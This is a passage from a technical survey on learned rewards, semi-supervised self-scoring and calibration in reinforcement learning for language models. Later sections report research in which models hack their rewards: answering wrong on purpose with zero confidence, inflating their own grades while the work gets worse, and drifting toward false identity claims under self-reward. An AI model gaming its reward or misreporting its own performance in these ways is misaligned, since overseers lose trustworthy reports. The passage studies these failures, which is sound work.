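The rewards r here are extrinsic, and γ, set to 0.99, gives slightly less weight to later ones.

### What the learned rewards captured

Zheng and colleagues compared agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the extrinsic reward, with or without a curiosity bonus. They used four grid-world tasks and plotted learning curves averaged over 30 runs.

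In Empty Rooms, the agent searched four rooms for an invisible goal that stayed in place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged visits to new squares until the agent found the goal, then encouraged it to return there. Agents learned faster with it than with the extrinsic reward or a bonus for rarely visited squares. Curiosity bonuses kept leading the agent away from the goal after it had found it. The learned reward came to encourage exploration without being programmed to, because exploring improved results across many lifetimes, and it stopped doing so once exploring no longer helped.

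On Random ABC, agents trained on the learned reward came close to a hand-written strategy of trying A, then C, then sticking with the better one. Key-Box added a key that the agent had to collect before opening any of three boxes. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as possible.

In the fourth task, objects A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward became negative for the object the agent usually collected. This made the policy less fixed, so the agent adapted quickly. The reward network could learn when to make this change because the swaps followed the same schedule in every lifetime.

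Removing the lifetime history from the network's input hurt performance on these tasks. Judging the reward by single episodes hurt performance on every task except Empty Rooms.

The learned reward had a large head start in these comparisons, because it had already been trained, while the baselines began every lifetime with no earlier experience. Its training took 200,000 updates, each using 64 lifetimes in parallel. Based on the settings in the paper's appendix, that comes to roughly 500 million steps for Empty Rooms, where one lifetime lasts at most 20,000 steps.

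MAML and RL² are fairer comparisons because they also learn from earlier lifetimes, but they transfer a policy rather than a reward. RL² did better than the learned reward when nothing about the agent changed, since its policy could already move around the grid. The agent with the learned reward started from a random policy and caught up with RL² later. It also outperformed MAML.

The learned reward worked better than MAML and RL² when Zheng and colleagues changed the agent. They reversed the movement controls, so that the left action moved the agent right and the up action moved it down. The policies from MAML and RL² performed badly, but the learned reward still trained new agents successfully. It also worked for agents that could move diagonally, and for agents using Q-learning, a different learning algorithm from the one used to train the reward. It transferred because it depended on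 where the agent ended up rather than on which action took it there. These results are encouraging, but the new agents still faced the same small grids and the same goals.

### When the extrinsic reward is rare, delayed or wrong

If agents never receive the extrinsic reward, the outer loop cannot learn. In the two-action example, if A and B both earned 0, the meta-gradient would be zero and the internal reward would stay at its initial values, which favor B. A rare reward can be enough if training covers many lifetimes. In Key-Box, some agents presumably opened a box by chance, and the reward network could then reward later agents for picking up the key.

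Once learned, an internal reward can guide an agent through long stretches with no extrinsic reward. Singh and colleagues tested an extreme case in which food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best internal reward made opening boxes rewarding from the start, so agents had practised finding and opening them for 10,000 steps by the time food appeared.

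A delayed reward is easier to handle than a missing one, because the agent can receive an internal reward at every step while the outer loop waits for the total extrinsic reward. The robot experiments support this for delays of 20 steps, though the result on Ant shows that the method doesn't always help.

A wrong extrinsic reward is more serious because its flaws carry over to the internal reward. Suppose a bug in the two-action example gives the extrinsic reward of 1 to B instead of A. The same calculation then moves η_A from 0.20 to −0.05 and η_B from 0.60 to 0.85. The internal reward becomes more effective at training the agent to choose the wrong action, while the measured extrinsic return rises as it would if the reward were correct.

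Sorg assumes that designers understand their own goals, but gives an example of how they can get them wrong. A designer might reward a self-driving car for arriving and penalise it for crashing, then find that it drives on the hard shoulder because nothing discourages that. Nothing would train a learned internal reward to discourage it either, and the learned reward might encourage it if the shoulder were faster.

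This approach can therefore correct an internal reward that rises while the extrinsic return falls, which the label-free methods above can't do. But it can't detect when the extrinsic reward fails to express what the designer wants. It also assumes the agent doesn't interfere with the updates to its own reward.

### Learning the whole update rule

An internal reward is only one part of a learning algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced Learned Policy Gradient, which learns a complete update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions.

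In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL, a much larger version from Google DeepMind. A shared neural network, the meta-network, determines how each agent in a large population updates its policy and predictions. Some predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so their uses can develop during training. The program measures how well the agents perform and uses a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network. The predictions came to reflect upcoming events such as large rewards.

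The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 on these games (the average after leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the scores), higher than earlier hand-designed rules. Since these games shaped the rule, the stronger evidence for a general learning method is that it also worked on games outside its training set, including ProcGen, a collection of randomly generated levels, and the dungeon game NetHack. Training on a wider range of environments produced a second rule, Disco103, and Oh and colleagues report that performance improved as they added more varied and complex environments.

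Methods other than meta-gradients can also find such rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches, including evolutionary search and language models that propose code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on language models, to find an algorithm that beat the best existing ones in games with hidden information. A rule written as code is easier to inspect than one stored in a neural network like DiscoRL's.

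DiscoRL changes how agents learn from rewards, but the environments still supply the rewards and so define success. Games score every attempt automatically. Most of a language model's work has no such score, so using results to correct the model's self-scores requires labelled answers.

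## Correcting the self-score when labels arrive

Most projects have a few labels, which may come from experts who mark some of the agent's answers, old exams with answer keys, or customers who report some of the failures. The agent has to score everything else itself. A small share of labels can help a lot in keeping the self-score accurate, but simply adding them to the training data achieves little.

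### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this setting. The agent practises in labelled situations, where a reward function scores its attempts, and in unlabelled ones, where it can act and observe the results but receives no reward. The goal is a policy that earns the highest expected reward across the whole range of situations. A self-driving car, for example, might first train on closed courses where engineers can measure everything, then keep learning on public roads where they can't.

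The simplest approach is to train the policy on the labelled situations and hope that it generalizes to the rest. Another is to train a reward predictor, a network that learns from the labelled situations to predict the reward from the agent's observations. The agent then uses these predictions as its self-score in unlabelled situations.

Finn and colleagues proposed a third method, called S3G. It first trains a policy in the labelled situations and records that policy's attempts as examples of good behaviour. It assumes that an attempt τ occurs with probability

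p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R is the total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. S3G then alternates between two updates. It adjusts a reward network to make the recorded attempts as probable as possible under this formula, using the current policy's attempts in the unlabelled situations to help estimate Z. It then trains the policy to earn more from that network.

They tested the methods on simulated robots, with these success rates in per cent:

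| Task | Change in the unlabelled situations | Policy from labelled situations only | Reward predictor | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | Obstacle height 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 65 | 29 | 79 | 36 |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | Arm up to 100 times heavier | 75 | 60 | 98 | 80 |
| Jumping over a wall | Wall 0.5 metres high instead of 0.2 | 56 | 73 | 79 | 86 |

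On two of these tasks, the agent performed worse after training on the predictor's rewards than with no further training. The predictor had learned from easier situations, and its scores may not have generalised to harder ones. S3G did better because its reward network also learned from the unlabelled attempts. It beat training with the true reward on two tasks, which fits Sorg's finding that the designer's reward isn't always the best one to learn from. But S3G infers its reward from the first policy's attempts, so it may also reward that policy's bad habits.

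### Relabelling stored experience

A reward predictor changes as new labels arrive, so its old scores go out of date. This is a problem for the many reinforcement learning algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Suppose an early predictor gave 0.9 to knocking a cup over, because the cup ended up in the right place. After more labels, it gives the same action 0.1. If the stored experience keeps the 0.9, the agent will keep learning to knock cups over.

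*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trains a reward predictor on a person's preferences between pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. Whenever the predictor changes, PEBBLE rescores all the agent's stored experience, so the agent can reuse it without learning from outdated scores.

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, used only stored experience. They had about 8,000 recorded attempts at each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, and labels identified between 181 and 371 of the attempts at each task as successful. The labels didn't show when in the recording the success occurred, so their method starts with a rough guess that every moment after a fixed time in a successful recording deserves a reward of 1 and everything else deserves 0.

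To refine this guess, they split the recordings in half and trained a predictor on each half. Each predictor then scored the half it hadn't seen, because on its own half it could return the rough labels it had memorised. Those scores became the training targets for the next pair of predictors. In several cases, agents trained on the refined scores performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true rewards. Agents that only copied the actions in the successful recordings reached between a third and two-thirds of that level. Konyushkova and colleagues also found that an imperfect reward predictor can still be useful.

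Group-relative training of language models usually generates new attempts at every step, which leaves less to relabel. Stored pseudo-labels and the preference pairs used in DPO can still go out of date, and the designer should rescore them whenever the evaluator changes.

### Why mixing is not enough

The most obvious way to use labels in language-model training is to reward labelled problems by their true answers and all other problems by the self-score. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TRAPO* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems. Training on the labelled problems alone gave an average of 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding the unlabelled problems with token-level entropy as the reward raised the average only to 40.0%, and adding them with majority voting lowered it to 39.2%. On tests in other subjects, both mixtures scored lower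 than the labelled problems alone.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* reports still less favourable results. Its experiments used true answers for a random 20% of the training problems and majority votes for the rest. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 35.5% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.5% when it trained on votes alone. Training on only the labelled 20% worked better than also including the problems labelled by vote.

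A label corrects the reward for one problem. It can improve the votes on other problems only indirectly, by improving the model that produces them. Because unlabelled problems greatly outnumber labelled ones, wrong votes can outweigh the corrections. To do better, the designer has to use the labels to decide which self-scores to trust.

### Filtering by how problems are learned

Yang and colleagues' method, TraPO, compares how the model's answers to different problems change during training. It first trains on labelled problems only, while recording a pass rate for every problem. For a labelled problem, the pass rate is the share of attempts that match the true answer. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the majority answer. After t passes through the data, each problem has a history

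T = [P₁, P₂, …, P_t]

TraPO compares each unlabelled history with T̄, the average history of the trusted problems:

similarity = (T · T̄) / (‖T‖ ‖T̄‖)

This is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two histories have the same shape. TraPO accepts an unlabelled problem if its similarity is above a fixed threshold or among the highest in the unlabelled set. Accepted problems join the trusted group, and the model trains on their majority answers. TraPO ignores the rest until they qualify.

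Suppose the trusted problems have average pass rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. An unlabelled problem with pass rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 has a similarity of 0.996, while one whose pass rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.3 has a similarity of 0.75. The model seems to be learning the first problem normally.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, show how much the filter adds:

| Method | Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Mathematics | Other subjects |
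|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, the best label-free method on mathematics | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Labels plus token-level entropy | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| Labels only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| Labels only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Labelling another 3,000 problems raised the mathematics average by 3.7 points, while TraPO gained 3.2 points from 3,000 unlabelled problems. The larger TraPO run roughly matched training on 45,000 labels. In Yang and colleagues' results, it scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), although they claim that it did better on every benchmark.

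The rule can also accept a wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer to a problem in 3, then 5, then 7 of its eight attempts. The pass rates are 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which are 1.25 times the trusted averages, so the similarity is the maximum of 1. Starting with labelled problems makes this less likely, since training on true answers should strengthen correct methods more often than wrong ones. But a misconception that the labelled problems don't test could still become more frequent in the same way.

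### Filtering by internal states

In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that TraPO also rejects most of the useful problems. The pass rate on a single problem often fluctuates even when the majority answer is right, so few pass-rate histories resemble the smooth average. Several researchers worked on both methods.

GeoMin instead uses the model's hidden state at the last token of each attempt. The hidden state is a list of numbers the model computes internally. As the model trains on labelled problems, the hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts begin to point in different directions. GeoMin fits a statistical distribution to each group of directions and updates both distributions as the model changes.

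For an unlabelled problem, GeoMin checks whether the majority attempts resemble correct ones and the minority resemble incorrect ones. In the eight-answer example, the five 12s should look incorrect and the two 15s correct, so the confidence score would be low and GeoMin would reject the vote. To set the cut-off, it fits two overlapping groups to the scores of all unlabelled problems and keeps the problems that probably belong to the higher-scoring group.

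In Zhu and colleagues' tests, 81.8% of the votes that TraPO accepted were right, but it found only 12.3% of the problems with correct votes. GeoMin found 88.5% of those problems, and 89.5% of the votes it accepted were right. Out of 1,000 problems with correct votes, TraPO would therefore find 123 and also accept about 27 wrong votes, while GeoMin would find 885 and accept about 104 wrong ones. GeoMin accepts more wrong votes in total, but they make up a smaller share of the training data.

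With labels for 10% of the problems, GeoMin brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 47.9% on mathematics, compared with 43.8% for TraPO and 46.7% for training with every label. Better filtering explains only part of GeoMin's lead over TraPO. When Zhu and colleagues removed the stage that uses unlabelled problems, GeoMin lost 1.7 points, so it would still have beaten TraPO. The labelled stage gives extra weight to problems on which the hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts are hard to tell apart, and this weighting seems to account for more than half of the lead.

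### Choosing what to label

A designer who can choose which problems to label should spend the budget where a label changes training most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures this with the Corrective Advantage Gap:

gap = ‖A − Ã‖ = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage attempt i would get from the true answer, and Ãᵢ is the advantage it gets from the vote. If the vote is right, the two are equal, so the gap is zero.

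In the eight-answer example, the vote gave each 12 an advantage of +0.77 and every other answer −1.29, while the true label gave each 15 an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer −0.58. The squared differences are about 1.83 for each of the five 12s, 9.14 for each of the two 15s and 0.51 for the 9. They add up to 27.9, and the gap is the square root of that sum, about 5.3.

Before buying the label, the designer doesn't know that 15 is right. The same eight attempts could have any of these gaps:

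| True answer | Correct attempts | Gap | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 | Confirms the vote and changes nothing |
| 15 | 2 | 5.3 | Reverses the update and rewards the correct attempts |
| 9 | 1 | 4.9 | Reverses the update and rewards the correct attempt |
| None of these | 0 | 2.8 | Cancels the harmful update but leaves nothing to reward |

If none of the model's attempts is correct, the true label prevents damage but can't show the model a better answer. Such a label is therefore less useful than one on a problem the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

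The gap also indicates how far the vote misdirects training. If the attempts push the model's parameters in unrelated directions with equal force, the cosine of the angle between the true update and the vote's update is

cos θ = 1 − gap² / (2G)

where G is the number of attempts. In the example, this is 1 − 27.9/16, or about −0.75, so the two updates point in largely opposite directions. The formula requires at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. In real models the attempts do influence related parameters, and the paper then proves only an upper limit on the cosine.

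Computing the gap requires the label, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. A small classifier estimates whether the vote is right from the model's hidden states, the lengths of the attempts and how the votes are split. If the vote looks unreliable, a second classifier estimates how many of the minority attempts are correct. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that none is correct, 20% that one is and 30% that two are. The expected gap is 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 4.9 + 0.3 × 5.3, or about 4.0. CARE buys labels for the problems with the highest expected gaps.

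The method uses votes only for the problems where they look most reliable, reduces their influence according to the estimated chance that they are right, and drops the remaining problems. For the larger models, it used labels on about 20% of the problems and votes on about 25%, and discarded more than half.

| Average on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
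|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% labelled, votes elsewhere | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% labelled by true gap, votes elsewhere | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% labelled | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE only estimates the gap, yet it did better than choosing which problems to label by the true gap. The method using the true gap still trained on every remaining vote, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. Discarding bad pseudo-labels therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right problems to label. Labelling the problems with the most varied answers, a common rule, was no better overall than choosing at random.

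The gap is calculated separately for each problem, so it can't show that ten wrong votes share a misconception. A designer may learn more by labelling one problem from each of several groups of similar mistakes than by labelling ten problems with the same mistake.

For problems that the model never solves, a worked solution is more useful than a final answer. In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that wrote its own coding tasks. If all the model's attempts at a task failed, the program could request a solution from a stronger solver. A request was more likely when the predicted success rate was low and the task was unfamiliar to the model. The requested solutions added less than 1.2% to the training data.

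### Calibrating the agent's judgment

Labels can also train the agent to evaluate itself more accurately. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that play text games. In one game, the agent must find ingredients and cook a meal. It earns points only for completing certain steps, so useful actions such as reading the cookbook earn nothing. The method, MISE, therefore has the model reread each finished attempt and mark every action +1 or −1 according to how much it helped.

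The untrained model's marks had clear biases. Llama 3 8B approved 81% of its "check inventory" actions, which only list what the agent is carrying. These made up 8.5% of its actions before training and 24.3% after training on its own marks together with the game's points.

MISE adds a third reward for marks that match the outcome:

r_C = 2 · clip(1.2 − 2|p_real − p_self|, 0, 1) − 1

Here p_real is the share of the available points that the agent earned, and p_self is the share of its actions that it approved. The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The reward is +1 if the two shares differ by 0.1 or less and −1 if they differ by 0.6 or more. An agent that earns 25% of the points and approves 60% of its actions gets a reward of 0.

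With this reward, inventory checks fell to 14.3% of actions, still well above the original share. Yao and colleagues also compared the model's marks with human judgments of 764 actions:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Marks that agree with human judgments, in per cent | Success in new cooking games, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 17.2 |
| Game points only | 68.1 | 24.5 |
| Game points and uncalibrated marks | 65.9 | 25.6 |
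| Game points and calibrated marks | 72.3 | 28.9 |
| Game points and random marks | 64.2 | 19.0 |

Uncalibrated marks added only about one point to the success rate, and calibration added another three. Random marks were worse than no marks.

The calibration reward compares totals, so it doesn't measure whether the model approved the right actions. A model that earns half the points could approve the useless half of its actions and still get the full reward. A model that earns no points and approves nothing also gets the full reward, since its self-score matches its result. In MISE, the rewards for game points and approved actions discourage this, but a scheme that relied on calibration alone would have no such safeguard.

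### When accurate confidence pays for wrong answers

The same problem arises when a model has to report how likely its answer is to be right. The Brier score, a common way to score such reports, gives a reward of −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. For a given answer, the model does best by reporting the true chance that the answer is right. But it can do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which always gets the maximum reward of 0.

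Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Adding a bonus of 1 for right answers helps only if the bonus is large enough compared with the penalty for poor calibration. If k is the strength of that penalty, the rewards are

right answer: f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)²

wrong answer: g(c) = −kc²

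A model that has a chance p of being right and reports c = p can expect to earn

p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p) = p − k·p(1 − p)

With k = 2 and p = 0.3, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so the scheme favors deliberate failure. This happens whenever p is below 0.5. With k = 1, the honest attempt scores p² on average (0.09 here), so trying is always better than failing on purpose.

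Tan and colleagues call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. Reporting the true chance of being right must maximise the expected reward. And the expected reward for honest reporting must rise with that chance, so that the model gains by answering as well as it can. For smooth functions f and g, they prove that these conditions hold if

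f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), with h(c) < 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

The first part rewards honest reports of confidence. With a true chance p, the slope of the expected reward is h(c)·(c − p), which is positive when c is below p and negative when it is above, so the reward peaks at c = p. The second part rewards effort by ensuring, together with the first, that a right answer never earns less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. The scheme with k = 2 does not meet this condition, because at a confidence of 0 a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

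In their experiments, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from source texts, after removing two of the texts at random. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Bonus with k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Bonus with k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
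| Brier score without a bonus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, accuracy fell most sharply on the hard questions, as the theory predicts, because an honest attempt at those has the lowest expected reward. Some models trained with hackable rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect of k = 2 varied between datasets, with accuracy hardly changing on one set of mathematics problems and falling almost to zero on another. A designer therefore can't conclude from one successful run that a reward scheme is safe from hacking.

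A reward based only on correctness is also safe from this kind of hacking, but it gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately, and models trained on it were overconfident. These guarantees all assume that answers are marked correctly. If the marking program rejects 10% of correct answers at random, a model that is always right will learn to report 90% confidence. If a majority vote decides which answers are correct, the model will learn to predict whether its answer is popular.

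### When a batch of labels arrives

Suppose 1,000 new labels arrive during training. The order in which the designer uses them matters, because a label that has already influenced the agent can no longer provide a fair test of it. A sensible order is:

1. Set labels aside. Draw 200 labelled problems at random for regular checks and another 200 for the audit set, and use the other 600 for training. Keep all attempts at a problem, and any near-copies of it, in the same group.
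2. Check the labels. Have a second person mark a small sample without seeing the first marks, and look for errors that share a cause.
3. Test the current evaluator on the 200 problems for regular checks before changing anything. Measure its ranking accuracy and how often its votes are right.
4. Update the evaluator. Train the reward predictor, filter or confidence scores on the 600 training labels, then repeat the test to see whether they improved.
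5. Rescore stored experience and pseudo-labels with the updated evaluator, and drop those it no longer supports.
6. Train the policy. Use true rewards for labelled problems, self-scores for problems that pass the filter, and nothing for the rest.
7. Choose the next problems to label. Spend most of the budget where labels should change training most, but pick some problems at random.

CARE updates the policy before its classifiers, which is reasonable when a few labels arrive at every step. When a large batch arrives, updating the evaluator first lets the new labels improve the self-scores on unlabelled problems immediately. If only 50 labels arrive, they will probably be more useful for checking the agent than for training it.

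The random picks in the last step are essential for later checks. CARE requests labels for problems where the vote looks wrong. Finding 180 wrong votes among 200 such problems therefore doesn't mean that 90% of all votes are wrong. Only a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities, can show how often the agent makes mistakes overall.

### Late and biased labels

How useful a late label is depends on what it describes. An answer key can be used to grade new attempts at the same problem, so it stays valid however much the model has changed. A human rating of an old attempt gives little information about what the model would write now. The rating can still help train a reward predictor, but using it to update the policy directly means learning from an older version's behaviour, which made training less stable in experiments by He and colleagues.

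Until labels arrive, the self-score continues to guide training without correction. If labels take longer to arrive than the model takes to collapse, the designer should pause training on self-scores or limit it to a small set of problems.

Delays can also hide failures. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program and 30 cause faults, but only 10 of those 30 show faults in the first week. Counting the other 90 changes as successes gives a success rate of 90%, when the true rate is 70%. Training on those early labels would reward 20 faulty changes. The designer should treat recent changes as unlabelled until most faults have had time to appear.

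Labels can be biased because they cover only certain kinds of work. Yang and colleagues tested such a case by combining 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects. TraPO averaged 56.9% on tests outside mathematics, close to the 57.8% achieved when all 2,000 problems were labelled. The best plain mixture reached 51.9%. A filter that learns from one subject can sometimes help in another, at least when the answers are short enough to compare.

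Labels that are consistently wrong are harder to recover from. If human raters favour long answers, a reward predictor will learn to favour them too, and a filter will accept self-scores that do the same. A calibration reward will train the model to be confident in long answers. Held-out labels from the same raters won't expose the error, because they reflect the same preference. The designer needs evidence from a different source, such as whether the advice in an answer worked when someone followed it.

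## What happens when an agent's own grade is its reward

In all the methods for using labels, the reward depended at least partly on outside evidence. Africa and Ting studied the case in which the agent's own grade is the entire reward. In their self-grading decision process, the agent receives a prompt s and produces a pair (y, g), where y is an answer and g is a grade between 0 and 1 that serves as the reward.

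When an agent's own grade is its reward, its answer affects the reward only if it changes the grade. An agent that writes nonsense and grades it 1 gets a higher reward than one that writes an excellent answer and honestly grades it 0.9.

### Why top marks beat honest work

Africa and Ting prove that top marks are the better choice at every step. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
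2. Some action always earns a reward of 1. Here, that action is any answer with a grade of 1.
3. Honest work earns at most r_task on average, and r_task is below 1.
4. The agent can give itself top marks at every step, whatever it did before.

Future rewards also count for slightly less than immediate ones, by a factor γ per step, with γ below 1. An agent that always gives itself top marks therefore earns

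1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can earn more, because no single step pays more than 1. Now suppose the agent works honestly for one step and does as well as possible afterwards. It earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Top marks therefore win by at least

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r_task = 1 − r_task

With r_task = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always gives itself top marks earns a total discounted reward of 10. An agent that is honest for one step and then gives itself top marks earns at most 9.8, and one that stays honest throughout earns at most 8.

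The third assumption rules out tasks the agent always gets right, because an honest grade on those is already 1 and inflating it would gain nothing. The fourth assumption fails if someone checks the grades and stops rewarding an agent that exaggerates.

The proof compares inflated grades with honest ones but doesn't compare the quality of the work. An excellent answer graded 1 earns the same reward as nonsense graded 1, so the agent has no incentive either to do good work or to avoid it. The proof also describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach in a limited number of rounds.

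### Testing the prediction

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Model grades its answer? | Reward |
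|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Ignored grade | Yes | External score |
| Paid grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's self-grade was its reward on summarisation, that grade rose to about 0.95, while the external score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't.

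Both grading conditions used the same prompts, so the difference of 0.37 isolates the effect of using the grade as the reward. Part of the difference comes from higher grades and part from worse summaries. If the model whose grades were ignored wrote summaries that scored about 0.20, like the control's, its average grade was about 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the model rewarded with its own grades. Higher grades would then account for 0.22 of the difference and worse summaries for 0.15.

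Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to the models' existing overconfidence. Part of this inflation may come from the external score, ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a grade of 0.75 could be reasonable for a summary that ROUGE scores at 0.20. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are either right or wrong, inflation in the ignored-grade condition was near zero or negative.

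Training also affected the ignored grades. Each update adjusted the probabilities of both the summary and the grade, so a good summary reinforced whatever grade followed it. The adjustments to the grade should cancel out on average because the grade had no influence on the reward, but over 500 rounds they could shift the grades by chance. Leaving the grade out of the update would give a cleaner comparison.

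When the model's own grade was its reward, inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that, early in training, a guaranteed top grade is more attractive on ambiguous tasks. The low figure may have a simpler explanation, because inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that always gives itself 1 and is right 80% of the time has an inflation of exactly 0.20. Low inflation on an easy task therefore doesn't show that the grades are honest.

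Llama mostly abandoned the tasks when its own grade was its reward, but Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward. Or Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had, since updates shrink towards zero once every grade is close to 1. The experiment doesn't show why the two models differed.

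### Sixty runs without marking criteria

In Africa and Ting's paid-grade condition, training directly reinforced high grades. Zhong (2026) removed that direct incentive in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give, without providing any criteria. That number became the answer's reward. The rating reply was rewarded only for naming a valid number.

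Zhong ran this 60 times. Half the runs used a plain request for a rating, and the other half used one telling the model that it was in training and could use the rating to shape itself. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the results varied widely. Some models wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to praise its own work in the answer, calling it "a full Band 10/10".

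The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions claimed various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to have feelings or be conscious, which the untrained model always denied. Zhong warns that many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, so these claims may reflect a habit of agreeing.

A score without criteria allows this drift because nothing fixes what a 9 means. Group-relative training uses only the differences between ratings, and Zhong's groups contained 16 answers to the same prompt. Suppose 15 answers get a 9 and one gets an 8. The standard formula gives the 8 an advantage of −3.87 and each 9 an advantage of +0.26. These values would be the same if the 8 were a 0, so a trivial one-point difference can affect training as much as a serious one.

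Such differences were likely from the start. When Zhong tested the untrained model with the plain request, it named a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and that number was 9 in 42 of them. If answers about universal love happen to get slightly higher ratings early in a run, training makes them more common. The updated model then gives the next ratings and may rate such answers even higher. In another run, different answers can happen to get higher ratings early on, and training can move in another direction.

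Zhong calls the study a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The drift could depend on the small model or the unusual prompts as well as the missing criteria. Runs with random ratings would show how much drift occurs when the ratings carry no information, and runs with a rubric would show whether criteria prevent it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. That framework could help separate these causes.

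### Ratings that rise while the essay doesn't improve

A model can exploit its own ratings even when its parameters don't change. In iterative self-refinement, the model writes a text, rates and criticises it under a second prompt, then revises it using the criticism. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each served as both author and judge, revising every essay five times.

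The judge rated grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10. Human readers with humanities backgrounds used the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay from one run.

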